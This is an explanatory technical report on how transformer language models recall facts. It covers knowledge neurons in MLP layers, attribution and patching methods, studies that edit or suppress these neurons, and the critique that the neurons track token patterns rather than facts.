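# Knowledge neurons and fact retrieval by MLP layers at the prediction position

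## Where a transformer could look up a fact

Language models can complete factual statements whose answers appear nowhere in the prompt. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", a capable model ranks "France" as one of the most likely next words. The link between the tower and the country must come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal computations of such models, disagree about which weights supply the link and at what point in the computation. Some claim that individual units, called "knowledge neurons", raise the probability of a particular fact's answer. The layout of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, limits where such a lookup can happen and what information it can use.

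A fact of this kind has a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation ("is in the country of"), and an attribute that the model has to predict (France). *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) uses this example among others, and this report uses the same prompt throughout.

### The residual stream and attention

A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token's position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as a context-free representation of the token, and every layer then adds to it twice, once from an attention block and once from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP):

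new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers read from it and write to it. In the largest version of GPT-2, the vector has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score for each of about 50,000 vocabulary tokens, then turns the scores into probabilities. The final token here is "of", so its position is the prediction position.

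An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. For a given position, each head computes how much weight to put on each position available to it, reads a transformed version of the residual streams there, and adds the weighted result to the current position's stream. The MLP processes each position separately. As Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, attention is the only component that passes information between positions. The vector at "of" therefore contains no information about the Eiffel Tower until a head moves it there. Much of the disagreement about factual recall is over whether the head moves the subject's identity, a set of its attributes, or the answer itself.

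Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that a head can read earlier positions only at its own depth in the network. If an MLP in layer 20 writes "France" into the stream at "Tower", the heads at "of" can read it from layer 21 onwards. A fact written at the subject in the last layer comes too late to affect the next word.

### The MLP as a key-value memory

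An MLP multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries in the middle are its neurons. Each neuron *i* has a key vector *k* that determines what it responds to, and an output vector *v* that it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation *a*. Leaving out a constant term in the output, the whole block computes

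output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, where aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ + bᵢ)

Here *x* is the input vector, *b* is a bias that acts as a threshold, and *f* is the non-linear function. A common choice for *f* is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

An invented example with two neurons shows how this could implement a lookup. Suppose the input has two entries. The first is 1 if the subject is the Eiffel Tower, and the second is 1 if the prompt asks for a country. Neuron A has the key (1, 1) and a bias of −1, while neuron B has the key (0, 2) and no bias. At "of" the input is (1, 1), so A's activation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and B's is 2. To keep things short, let each output vector list what the neuron adds to the scores of "France" and "Italy": (3, 0) for A and (1, 1) for B. The MLP's output is

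1 × (3, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (5, 2)

and France leads by three. If the prompt asks for the tower's designer instead, the input becomes (1, 0), both activations are zero and the MLP writes nothing. Neuron A needs the subject and the relation together. Neuron B responds to the relation alone and raises both countries equally.

The transformer's inventors mentioned the possibility of reading the MLP block as a memory in 2017, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) then examined what a trained model's memories contain. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They gave graduate students in language processing the 25 text beginnings that activated each neuron most strongly, and the students found at least one recurring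 pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the pattern was often a shared last word, such as "substitutes", and in the upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows.

The evidence was weaker for the neurons' outputs. For each neuron, the researchers compared the top-scoring token from its output vector with the word that actually followed its strongest trigger text. The two matched for almost no neurons in the lower ten layers and for up to 3.5% of neurons in higher layers, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Single neurons also did not usually determine a layer's output. Between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring token differed from that of every one of its neurons.

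These experiments concerned patterns in text and likely next words. They did not test whether a neuron holds the association between a subject and its attribute. The formula for the output does not show this either, because it is true of any MLP of this form, whatever its neurons do. A neuron as specialized as A may be rare. Beckmann and Queloz explain that one neuron can help represent dozens or hundreds of different features, so a fact may correspond to a direction spread over many neurons.

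### What the subject position has access to

In GPT-type models, a causal mask in the attention blocks sets the weight on all later positions to zero, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the residual stream at "Tower" can draw only on "The Eiffel Tower", so its contents are identical to those in "The Eiffel Tower was designed by". Any lookup by the MLPs at that position therefore happens without information about whether the prompt asks for the tower's country or its designer.

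Where the lookup can happen depends on word order. In "The capital of France is", the relation comes first, so attention can carry "capital of" into the residual stream at "France". An MLP there could supply "Paris" directly, as neuron A would. Many ordinary questions have this form, such as "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?" An experiment that uses only subject-first prompts provides little evidence about where the lookup happens in relation-first prompts.

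BERT has no causal mask. It fills in a blank in a sentence, and every position can draw on the words on both sides, so the subject's position has access to the relation in any word order. Evidence from BERT about when a lookup happens therefore does not necessarily apply to GPT-type models. Geva and colleagues expected their interpretation of the MLP to extend to BERT because the formula is the same, but they left testing this to later work.

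The prediction position comes after both the subject and the relation in either word order, so a lookup there can always depend on the question. A lookup at a word between the subject and the prediction position can also depend on it. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, for example, the position of "country" already has access to the subject and most of the relation.

### Two accounts and their mixtures

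According to the first account, subject enrichment, the MLPs at "Tower" write many of the subject's attributes into the stream, whatever relation follows. For the Eiffel Tower, these might include "Paris", "iron", "Gustave" and "France". Attention at the prediction position then selects the country. On this view, the neurons that supply "France" act at the subject, so an MLP at "of" has little left to retrieve.

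In query-dependent retrieval, the model looks up the fact later, at "of". Attention brings enough information there to identify the subject, and an MLP combines it with the relation and writes "France". The two accounts make different predictions for a prompt about the tower's designer. Under enrichment, the model would still write "France" into the residual stream at "Tower", while under query-dependent retrieval it would have no reason to produce "France".

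Efficiency alone doesn't settle where a transformer looks up a fact. Enrichment uses room in the residual stream for attributes that aren't needed to answer the prompt, and Elhage and colleagues expect that room to be scarce, because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. But enrichment can recall several facts in one response to a subject. In an idealised example from Beckmann and Queloz, a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature adds the bridge's city, completion date and designer in one step. Query-dependent retrieval avoids writing the unneeded attributes, but it requires something that responds to the combination of subject and relation, and it can start only once the subject's information has reached the prediction position.

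A model may also do some of both. Chughtai and colleagues studied Pythia 2.8B and found several partial contributions that add up at the prediction position. Some attention heads read an attribute from the subject regardless of the relation. One still raised the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads read the relation and raised the scores of many countries. The MLPs at the last token also raised many attributes of the requested kind without favouring the correct one, much as neuron B does. The model predicts France because the contributions overlap on it. The paper compares this to a test for divisibility by six that gives a number one point if it is divisible by two, one point if it is divisible by three, and requires more than 1.5 points, so the number must meet both conditions.

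This possibility weakens any inference from position alone. A component at "of" has access to both the subject and the relation, but it may respond to only one of them. To establish that retrieval depends on the query, an experiment has to vary the subject and the relation separately and show that the component's output depends on the combination. According to *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), the standard account in the literature is still that subject information accumulates at the subject's last token, and recent refinements include additive mechanisms.

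### Storage, visibility and necessity

"Where does the model recall the fact?" can mean at least three things, and they need not have the same answer.

The question of where a transformer looks up a fact can mean where its weights store an association, such as the one between the Eiffel Tower and France. This is hard to establish even by editing the weights. Geva and colleagues (2023) cite a finding by Hase and others that a fact can be changed by editing locations other than those where localisation methods place it. A successful edit shows that the edited weights can control the answer, but not that they stored the fact before the edit.

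The second question is which component first makes the answer visible, meaning that "France" is the top token when a researcher decodes the component's output. That component may have retrieved the fact, or it may have copied it from another position where it was one attribute among many. The third question is which component is necessary for the answer. A head that only carries the subject's name to the token "of" may be necessary even though it stores no fact about France. Conversely, if two neurons both write "France", the model may still answer correctly when either one is removed.

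A model can also store a fact but fail to produce it when asked. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes a model that learned facts from statements only. On requests for capitals in the form of a list, changing the ending of the request from a colon to "is" raised the share of exact answers from 0.002 to 0.814. Placing an unrelated 30-token passage before the request did not change which forms worked. The weights held the facts in both cases, but whether the model produced them depended on the last few words. The state just before the answer is therefore a natural place to look for what controls retrieval, though this does not show that the MLPs at that position contain the facts.

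### Measuring tools

The logit lens converts an intermediate state into vocabulary scores, using the step that the model itself applies only after its last layer. nostalgebraist (2020) used it on the middle layers of GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT*. At the token "of", the lens shows the layer where "France" becomes the highest-scoring token. The lens reveals only part of what a state contains, so an answer it does not show may still be present in another form. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

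Direct logit attribution applies the same conversion to the output of a single head, neuron or MLP. This works because the final state is a sum of such outputs and the conversion is approximately linear. In the invented example, it credits A with three points for "France" and B with two. It counts only direct effects, so if a head carries an attribute from an MLP at "Tower" to "of", the head gets all the credit. The method therefore favours late components when used to trace where a fact came from.

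To suppress, or ablate, a component, researchers set its output to zero and measure what changes. Some instead substitute an average, a random value or a value from another input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists all of these as variants. Whether a neuron appears to matter can depend on what the experimenter measures. Removing neuron A leaves "France" and "Italy" with scores of 2 each, so the lead disappears. Removing neuron B lowers the score for "France" from 5 to 3 and the score for "Italy" from 2 to 0, so B matters if the experimenter tracks the score for "France" but not if they track its lead over "Italy", which is still 3.

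Activation patching copies an internal state from one prompt's run into another's. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the procedure with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs both, then repeats the Colosseum prompt with the state at one layer and position replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied state was sufficient to cause the change in that context. That state may have contained "Paris", or only the identity of the tower, which later layers used to retrieve the city. Copying the subject's initial token vectors would also change the answer, even though no lookup has taken place at that point.

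## How knowledge neurons are found

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021; published in the 2022 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics) introduced the term "knowledge neuron" and a procedure for finding such neurons in BERT. The procedure scores each MLP neuron at the prediction position by how much it raises the probability of the correct attribute. It keeps the neurons with high scores, then drops those that do not recur when the wording of the fact changes.

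### The prompts and the search area

The prompts are fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They come from ParaRel, a collection of expert-written templates for 38 relations. The templates for one relation include "[X] is a member of [Y]" and "[X] is affiliated with [Y]", where X is the subject and Y the attribute. Dai and colleagues kept the 34 relations with at least four templates, which average 8.63 templates each. They filled in the subjects of 27,738 facts to produce 253,448 prompts. Every attribute had to fit into a single blank.

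Dai and colleagues searched for knowledge neurons in BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. They searched only at the masked token, not at the subject's position, so each prompt had 36,864 candidates. This restriction is why all the knowledge neurons in the paper act at the prediction position.

### The attribution score

The score adapts integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017 for measuring how much each input, such as a pixel, contributes to a network's output. Let *a* be a neuron's actual activation on a prompt, and let P(*z*) be the probability of the correct attribute when the experimenter sets that activation to *z* and leaves the rest of the model to run as usual. The gradient P′(*z*) is the rate at which the probability rises as the activation increases. The score adds up this gradient while the activation grows from zero to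 its actual value:

Attr = a × ∫₀¹ P′(s·a) ds

As written, the formula has a simple solution. By the fundamental theorem of calculus the integral equals P(a) − P(0), the probability with the neuron at work minus the probability with the neuron switched off. The score is therefore the effect of suppressing that one neuron. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 evenly spaced steps:

Attr ≈ (a/20) × Σₖ₌₁²⁰ P′(k·a/20)

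In the invented example from the previous section, neuron A had an activation of 1 and added 3 to the score of "France". Suppose "France" and "Italy" are the only possible answers. With A switched off they tie, so the probability of "France" is 0.5. At half of A's activation it is 0.818, and at full activation 0.953. A's exact score is 0.953 − 0.5 = 0.453, and the 20-step sum gives 0.437. A single gradient at full activation would give only 0.136, because the probability is by then close to 1 and can rise little further, which is why the method adds up gradients along the way.

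The flattening may matter less for real neurons, most of which have small effects. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, changed neuron activations on a set of factual prompts and found a linear relationship between activations and outputs. Where the relationship is linear, one gradient is enough to estimate a neuron's effect, instead of twenty.

Neuron B, which raises "France" and "Italy" equally, scores zero in this two-word example. With a real vocabulary it would score above zero, because raising every country also raises "France" relative to words like "iron" and "the". A high score therefore doesn't show that a neuron is specific to the fact. The score also depends on the starting activation, which is zero here. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses a more general form of the score that replaces zero with a baseline value. If that baseline were the neuron's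 average activation on prompts of the same relation, a neuron like B would score low.

### One neuron at a time or a whole layer

The formula changes one neuron and leaves the others unchanged, but the paper's running time suggests that the actual computation scaled all the neurons of a layer together. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds on average for a fact with nine prompts. Scoring 36,864 neurons separately, in 20 steps on nine prompts, would take about 6.6 million gradient computations, or half a million per second, far more than their graphics processors could do with BERT-base. Scaling a whole layer at once gives the gradients of all its neurons in one computation, which reduces the total to 2,160.

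Joint scaling changes what the score means, because it gives credit to neurons with overlapping effects even when the model could do without any one of them. If neuron A has an exact twin that also adds 3 to "France", and both are active, "France" leads by six points and has a probability of 0.998. Switching off either twin lowers the probability only to 0.953, so the formula as written gives each a score of 0.045. If both are scaled up from zero together, they share the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.998, and each scores 0.249.

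Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) explain in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that when integrated gradients follow a path through a whole layer, the scores add up to the effect of resetting every neuron in that layer. The equality fails for a subset of neurons, and knowledge neurons are always a subset. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues reset the 10% of neurons whose activations had changed most from a blank image. Integrated gradients predicted the effect about as badly as a single gradient multiplied by the change in activation, but they warn that this similarity may not hold elsewhere.

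Integrated gradients can be extended to neurons inside a network in other ways. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) scales the network's input, which changes the neurons' activations in turn, and calls the resulting measure conductance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that the many later variants need not satisfy the axioms that justified the original method. Two papers that both report "integrated gradients" for neurons may therefore rank them by different quantities.

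### From scores to a few neurons

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues keep every neuron that scores above 0.2 times the highest score. They expect some of these neurons to respond to grammar or to particular words in the prompt. To remove those, they keep only the neurons selected for more than a given share of a fact's paraphrases. The share starts at 70%, and they adjust it in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons for the relation is between two and five.

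The procedure finds 4.13 neurons per fact on average. The number is small because of how the procedure was tuned, so it does not show that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons. A looser filter would return more neurons, and the first threshold can exclude any number of weaker contributors.

The filter would also pass a neuron that promotes "Dublin" wherever that word is likely, because paraphrases of a fact differ in wording but have the same subject and answer. In *knowledge neurons*, an open-source replication, the example prompts for "Paris" include both "The capital of france is" and "The eiffel tower is situated in", which state different facts with the same answer. The replication's list of planned improvements includes negative examples that express a different fact in the same way. Critics have since argued that the neurons track token patterns of this kind, and others have found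 that a fact's neurons change with its phrasing.

### Specificity, position and layer

Two facts of the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while two facts of different relations shared 0.09. For comparison, Dai and colleagues ranked neurons by activation alone and applied the same filter. This gave 3.96 neurons per fact, with 2.85 shared between facts of the same relation and 1.92 between facts of different relations. The neurons found by attribution are therefore far more specific to individual facts. But about 30% of a fact's knowledge neurons also appear for another fact of the same relation, so some of them probably respond to the relation or the type of answer.

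Most of the neurons were in BERT's top layers, but this doesn't show that BERT retrieves facts late, because the attribution score would be high whether these neurons retrieve the answer or only strengthen it. BERT has no causal mask, so an MLP at "Ireland" could supply "Dublin" in an early layer, and attention could copy it to the blank before the top layers.

### Switching the neurons off and doubling them

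Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Neurons chosen by activation ranking had almost no effect. Setting them to zero lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27%.

These changes are relative, so a 29% fall could lower the correct answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.64, leaving it the top answer, or from 0.010 to 0.007, when it was already very unlikely. Dai and colleagues describe no step that limits the search to facts BERT gets right, and they do not report how often the top answer changed in these experiments. The direction of the effect is unsurprising because the score already estimates the effect of suppression. The experiment mainly confirms that this estimate still holds when several neurons change at once.

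The open-source replication found similar results with a slightly different version of BERT, although suppression affected unrelated facts somewhat more than in the original. *Darkness Visible* (2026), a preprint, applied the attribution method to layer 11 of a model on 20 prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points, the opposite of the earlier results. Eight neurons each appeared in the lists for 16 to 19 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Berlin" and "Jupiter".

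*Darkness Visible* concludes that these neurons route information and push the prediction towards function words such as "the", while attention supplies the fact. More generally, it argues that integrated gradients measure influence, not storage. The rise in probability when the neurons are removed is still puzzling, because removing a neuron with a positive score should lower the probability. The ranking may have included neurons with large negative scores, or the neurons may interact. Twenty prompts and a single layer are also a narrow basis for a claim about the neurons in BERT, where the paraphrase filter had removed many candidates.

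### Testing the neurons on text from the web

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the neurons respond to sentences outside ParaRel. They used Bing to collect 210,217 texts that contained both the subject and the attribute of a fact, and hid the attribute. They also collected 266,020 texts that contained the subject, whether or not they also contained the attribute, and hid a random word in each. The average activation of the knowledge neurons was 0.485 on the first set, 0.019 on the second, and −0.018 on randomly chosen text.

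Texts of the first kind are more likely to express the fact, but they are also the only kind in which the missing word is always the attribute. A neuron that becomes active whenever "Dublin" would fit the blank could therefore produce the same gap.

The individual examples are more informative because the subject and attribute stay the same within each pair. The two neurons for Dublin had an average activation of 6.36 on a text about a trip to "the capital and largest city of Ireland", and −0.30 on one about enjoying the Dublin experience in "Ireland's famed city". For Kuwait and Asia, the average was 6.63 on a sentence calling Kuwait one of the smallest countries in Asia, and −0.48 on a notice about the Asia Society's content on Kuwait. The neurons therefore respond to more than the presence of the two names. But the first text in each pair also makes the missing word much easier to guess,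 so these examples don't establish whether the neurons represent the fact or only a likely word.

### Changing facts and erasing relations

If knowledge neurons control a fact, changing their output vectors should change the answer. Dai and colleagues tested this on ten facts per relation that BERT had learned. They first excluded neurons shared by 10% or more of the relation's facts. They then subtracted the old answer's embedding (the vector that represents the word inside the model) from each remaining neuron's output vector and added eight times the embedding of a new answer. With about four neurons changed per fact, BERT stopped predicting the old answer in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer became its top prediction in 34.4%. The same change to random neurons gave rates of 4.7% and 0.0%.

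This is better evidence than the suppression results because it is based on how often the answer changed, but it doesn't show that the neurons stored the old fact. The edit writes the new word directly into the output of a neuron that is active at the blank, and editing any active neuron might work too. Random neurons are a weak comparison because many are probably close to inactive on the prompt, and changing the output vector of an inactive neuron does nothing. Neurons with equal activation but low attribution scores would have been a harder test.

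In the second case study, Dai and colleagues tried to erase four relations that involve personal information. For each relation, they took the 20 knowledge neurons found most often across its facts and set their output vectors to zero. They measured the effect using perplexity, which rises as the model gives the correct words lower probabilities.

| Erased relation | Its perplexity before and after | Perplexity of other relations before and after |
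|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450.0 → 2,996.0 (+106.6%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1.1%) |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+36.7%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4.2%) |
| Occupation | 2,279.0 → 5,202.0 (+128.2%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4.3%) |
| Work location | 58.0 → 140.0 (+141.2%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10.1%) |

The damage fell mostly on the targeted relation. But a perplexity of 1,450 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 1,450 for the correct word, so BERT could predict few of the birthplaces to begin with. For citizenship, the relation it predicted best, the typical probability fell only from about 3.6% to 2.6%, so those facts were far from erased. And because the 20 neurons are the ones a relation's facts share, their selective effect is better evidence about relations than about single facts.

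### Value neurons and query neurons

GPT-type models, which use a causal mask, are better for studying the order of events. The open-source replication extended the original method to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo by scoring neurons at the last token, and averaged the scores when an answer had several tokens. Gradients take a lot of compute in larger models. Llama-7B, for example, has 32 layers with 11,008 MLP neurons each, more than 350,000 in total.

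Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, replaced the gradients with a score that needs one run of the model. Let *x* be the residual stream at the last token just before the MLP adds its output, and let *a·v* be what one neuron adds. The score compares the log probability of the answer *w* with and without that addition:

score = log p(w | x + a·v) − log p(w | x)

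Both probabilities come from decoding the intermediate state, as with the logit lens, so the score measures only direct effects. Yu and Ananiadou call neurons with high scores "value neurons".

The formula includes the existing stream because a neuron's effect depends on the scores that words already have. In an example from the paper, four words have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the first has a probability of 0.03. A neuron that adds 3 to the first word's score and 1 to each of the others raises this probability to 0.20. A neuron that adds 6 to the first and 4 to each of the others has the same effect, although it looks twice as strong when decoded alone.

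Where studies locate knowledge in a model depends partly on whether they score neurons by probability or log probability. The probability of the answer stays low through most of the network and climbs steeply near the end, so a score based on probability picked neurons only from layers 23 to 31 of Llama-7B. The log probability starts to rise earlier, and the top neurons under that score came from layers 17 to 31.

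Yu and Ananiadou tested the score on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months, using only those for which the model already ranked the right answer in its top ten. Zeroing the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons for each question cut the average probability of the answer from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B, and from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT2-large. In Llama-7B, zeroing ten neurons chosen by decoding each one alone cut it to 10.8%, while zeroing ten chosen by activation raised it slightly, to 22.9%. All seven rival scores were single-run scores. The paper does not compare the score with gradient methods, which it lists as a limitation, so it does not establish that value neurons are better candidates than those of Dai and colleagues.

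Zeroing 100 MLP neurons and 200 comparable units in the attention heads removed more than 99% of the answer's probability in both models, while zeroing the same number of random units removed 0.14%. Many other neurons also contribute to the answer, so this drop doesn't show that a few hundred units contain the fact. For capitals in Llama-7B, the scores of all MLP neurons add up to 5.1 and those of the top 100 to 6.3, but the positive scores alone add up to 77.6. Thousands of smaller contributions for and against the answer nearly cancel, so removing the top 100 can tip the total against it even though they account for only about 8% of the support.

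A value neuron's activation depends on how well the residual stream matches its key. The stream is a sum of earlier outputs, so each output's contribution to the match is its inner product with the key. Yu and Ananiadou use this inner product to find what they call "query neurons", which help activate value neurons but need not directly increase the answer's probability.

In both models, the value neurons in the MLPs got most of their activation from middle and later attention layers. The units in those attention layers depended on MLP neurons in early and middle layers, called query neurons, which could be at any position in the prompt. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons lowered the answer's probability by 95% on average, while zeroing 1,000 random neurons lowered it by about 1%. A search limited to the last token would miss the query neurons.

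This chain is consistent with both accounts of recall. The early neurons might retrieve attributes of the subject or only help to identify it. When Yu and Ananiadou decoded the neurons into words, few of the query neurons made sense. The value neurons were easier to interpret but often general. One in GPT2-large favoured Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland and several other countries, much as neuron B does.

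Other researchers have cited and extended the score. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025), a paper on transferring knowledge between models of different sizes, cites it as representative of current neuron-level attribution. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) extends it to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs. The extended score includes the router's weights in each neuron's contribution.

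### Query-relevant neurons for longer answers

All of these methods score the probability of one word or token, or an average over a few. To handle answers that are whole phrases, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, turn each question into a multiple-choice question with wrong options from the same field, and instruct the model to reply with a letter only. They then need to explain only the probability of a single letter, however long the answer is.

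Chen and colleagues keep the integrated gradients of Dai and colleagues, with 16 steps, and adapt them to the MLPs of models such as Llama. In these MLPs, the activation is the product of two numbers, one of which gates the other. Chen and colleagues attribute to the ungated number because this gave better results in their trials. The same choice arises in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), which uses integrated gradients to look for neurons in Llama 3 that respond to grammatical categories. Nothing in the score is specific to facts, so the method can also be used for grammar.

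To remove neurons that merely help to produce a letter, Chen and colleagues shuffle the options and add up scores over three prompt templates. They then multiply each neuron's score by a factor that shrinks the more often the neuron turns up for other questions:

factor = log(number of questions / (number of questions where the neuron appears + 1))

With 552 questions, a neuron that appears for only one of them gets a factor of 5.62, and one that appears for 137 gets 1.39 (using natural logarithms). The final step takes the top 20 neurons and discards any that appear for more than 30% of the questions. About 13 neurons per question remain for school subjects and 15 for factual questions in six languages. As with BERT, these numbers depend largely on the cut-offs.

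Chen and colleagues judge the neurons they find by how much more these affect related questions than unrelated ones. For school subjects in Llama-2-7B, suppressing query-relevant neurons changed the probability of the right letter 5.6 times as much on related questions as on unrelated ones. The original knowledge-neuron method, applied to the same multiple-choice prompts, had a ratio of 1.0, so its neurons affected both kinds of question equally. For language questions, the ratio was 36.0 with Chen and colleagues' method and 1.8 with the original. Much of the gain came from removing common neurons; without that step, the ratio for languages was 8.5. Many of the discarded neurons were in the top layer and decoded mainly to option letters, punctuation or words such as "and".

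The effect on actual answers was more modest. Suppressing the query-relevant neurons or doubling their activations changed between 12.6% and 24.8% of predictions from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The neurons were mainly in layers 15 to 18 and around layer 30 of 32. These locations are hard to compare with those found by Dai and colleagues or by Yu and Ananiadou, because a multiple-choice prompt already contains the correct answer and the model has to recognise it and name its letter. A neuron that helps with this task may be relevant to the question without supplying the attribute.

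## Whether knowledge neurons hold facts or token patterns

The knowledge neuron thesis claims that language models recall facts through MLP weights that act as a key-value memory, with a few neurons responsible for each fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) challenged this thesis in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* Grammar, like a fact, can determine which word a model should predict. In "Carl cures those horses", for example, grammar requires "those" rather than "that". They used the method of Dai and colleagues to search for the neurons behind such words.

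Niu and colleagues consider the thesis an oversimplification at best. They think MLPs store "token expression patterns", which are regularities in word use that often resemble linguistic or factual categories without matching them. They give four reasons. First, the search finds neurons for grammar as well as for facts. Second, the grammar neurons also affect words that merely tend to accompany plurals. Third, editing the neurons rarely changes the model's answer. Fourth, edits to facts often don't carry over to other sentences that should change with them.

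### Neurons for "these" and "those"

The test sentences come from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which a small difference makes one sentence ungrammatical. Niu and colleagues took 1,000 pairs in which a determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those") appears next to a noun, with 283 different determiner-noun combinations. They put each combination into all 1,000 sentences, hid the determiner and had BERT fill it in. They then searched for neurons as they would for a fact, using the 1,000 sentences in place of the fact's paraphrases.

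Two neurons stood out. One, in BERT's tenth layer, passed the filter for 100% of the combinations with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". The other, in the eleventh layer, passed for 93% of the combinations with "this", 75% of the combinations with "that" and none with "these" or "those". An appendix to the paper gives slightly different figures for the second neuron, 88% for "this" and 81% for "that".

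The appendix also lists neurons that fit less well. One in the top layer passed for 92% of the combinations with "this" and 90% with "that", but Niu and colleagues excluded it because it also scored strongly in 3% of those with "these". Another passed for 85% of the combinations with "that" and almost never for the other three words, so it seems to respond to a single word. When BERT had to fill in the noun instead of the determiner, the search found more than 20 neurons for each grammatical number. The search can therefore find a neuron for a grammatical category, a neuron for one word, or a large group of neurons.

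The paraphrase filter of Dai and colleagues can remove neurons that respond to grammar only if the grammar varies between prompts. In the BLiMP prompts, the number of the noun never varies within a combination, so the filter keeps the neurons that respond to it. This shows that the procedure finds neurons that respond to whatever a set of prompts has in common, but not that the neurons it finds for "The capital of Ireland is" respond to grammar. Dai and colleagues had already described the method as applicable to other kinds of knowledge.

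### How closely grammar and facts match

To support a common mechanism, Niu and colleagues compare the neurons for grammar with those for facts. They count how many neurons pass the filter at its initial setting of 70%, and they record the setting that finally leaves two to five neurons. They also introduce a measure of how similar the attribution scores are from prompt to prompt. They write the scores of all neurons on one prompt as a vector, scale it to length 1, and put the vectors of *n* prompts side by side in a matrix. The measure is

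R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix, which shows how far the vectors point in a common direction. The squares of all the singular values add up to *n*. If the vectors are parallel, the first square takes up the whole sum and the measure is 1. If they are all at right angles to one another, each square is 1 and the measure is 0. Between these extremes it behaves like an average: if every pair of vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.56, the measure is also 0.56.

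This measure captures how consistently prompts draw on the same neurons, although Niu and colleagues call it a measure of localisation. It would still be 1 if every prompt drew equally on the same 10,000 neurons, and a mechanism spread that widely would not be considered local.

| Model | R² for agreement of determiner and noun | R² for facts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 |
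| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.24–0.48 | 0.16–0.80 |

In BERT, the focus of the paper's main text, the scores for grammar fall within the range for facts. That range covers 34 relations and is so wide that the match is weak evidence of a common mechanism. In GPT-2 the two ranges don't overlap on this measure or the other two, so the claim that grammar and facts are equally localised fails for that model. With the filter at 70%, for example, 0.06 to 1.32 neurons remained for agreement, compared with 1.5 to 42 for facts.

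In BERT, both kinds of neuron were also mostly in the top layers, so being near the top doesn't show that a neuron is factual. In GPT-2, 11 of the 14 neurons listed for singular nouns after a determiner were in the first layer. Prompts for GPT-2 have to stop just before the noun, so they often end with the determiner, and a neuron in the first layer can respond to that word directly.

Comparing the neurons themselves gives more direct evidence. *Darkness Visible* identifies by number the eight layer-11 neurons that recurred across its factual prompts. Four of them, numbers 1611, 2044, 2173 and 2910, also appear among the roughly twenty layer-11 neurons that Niu and colleagues list for grammar in GPT-2. Three of the four are listed for "himself" and one for singular verbs. The layer has 3,072 neurons in both papers, so two random lists of these lengths would share 0.05 neurons on average.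 The papers almost certainly describe the same units.

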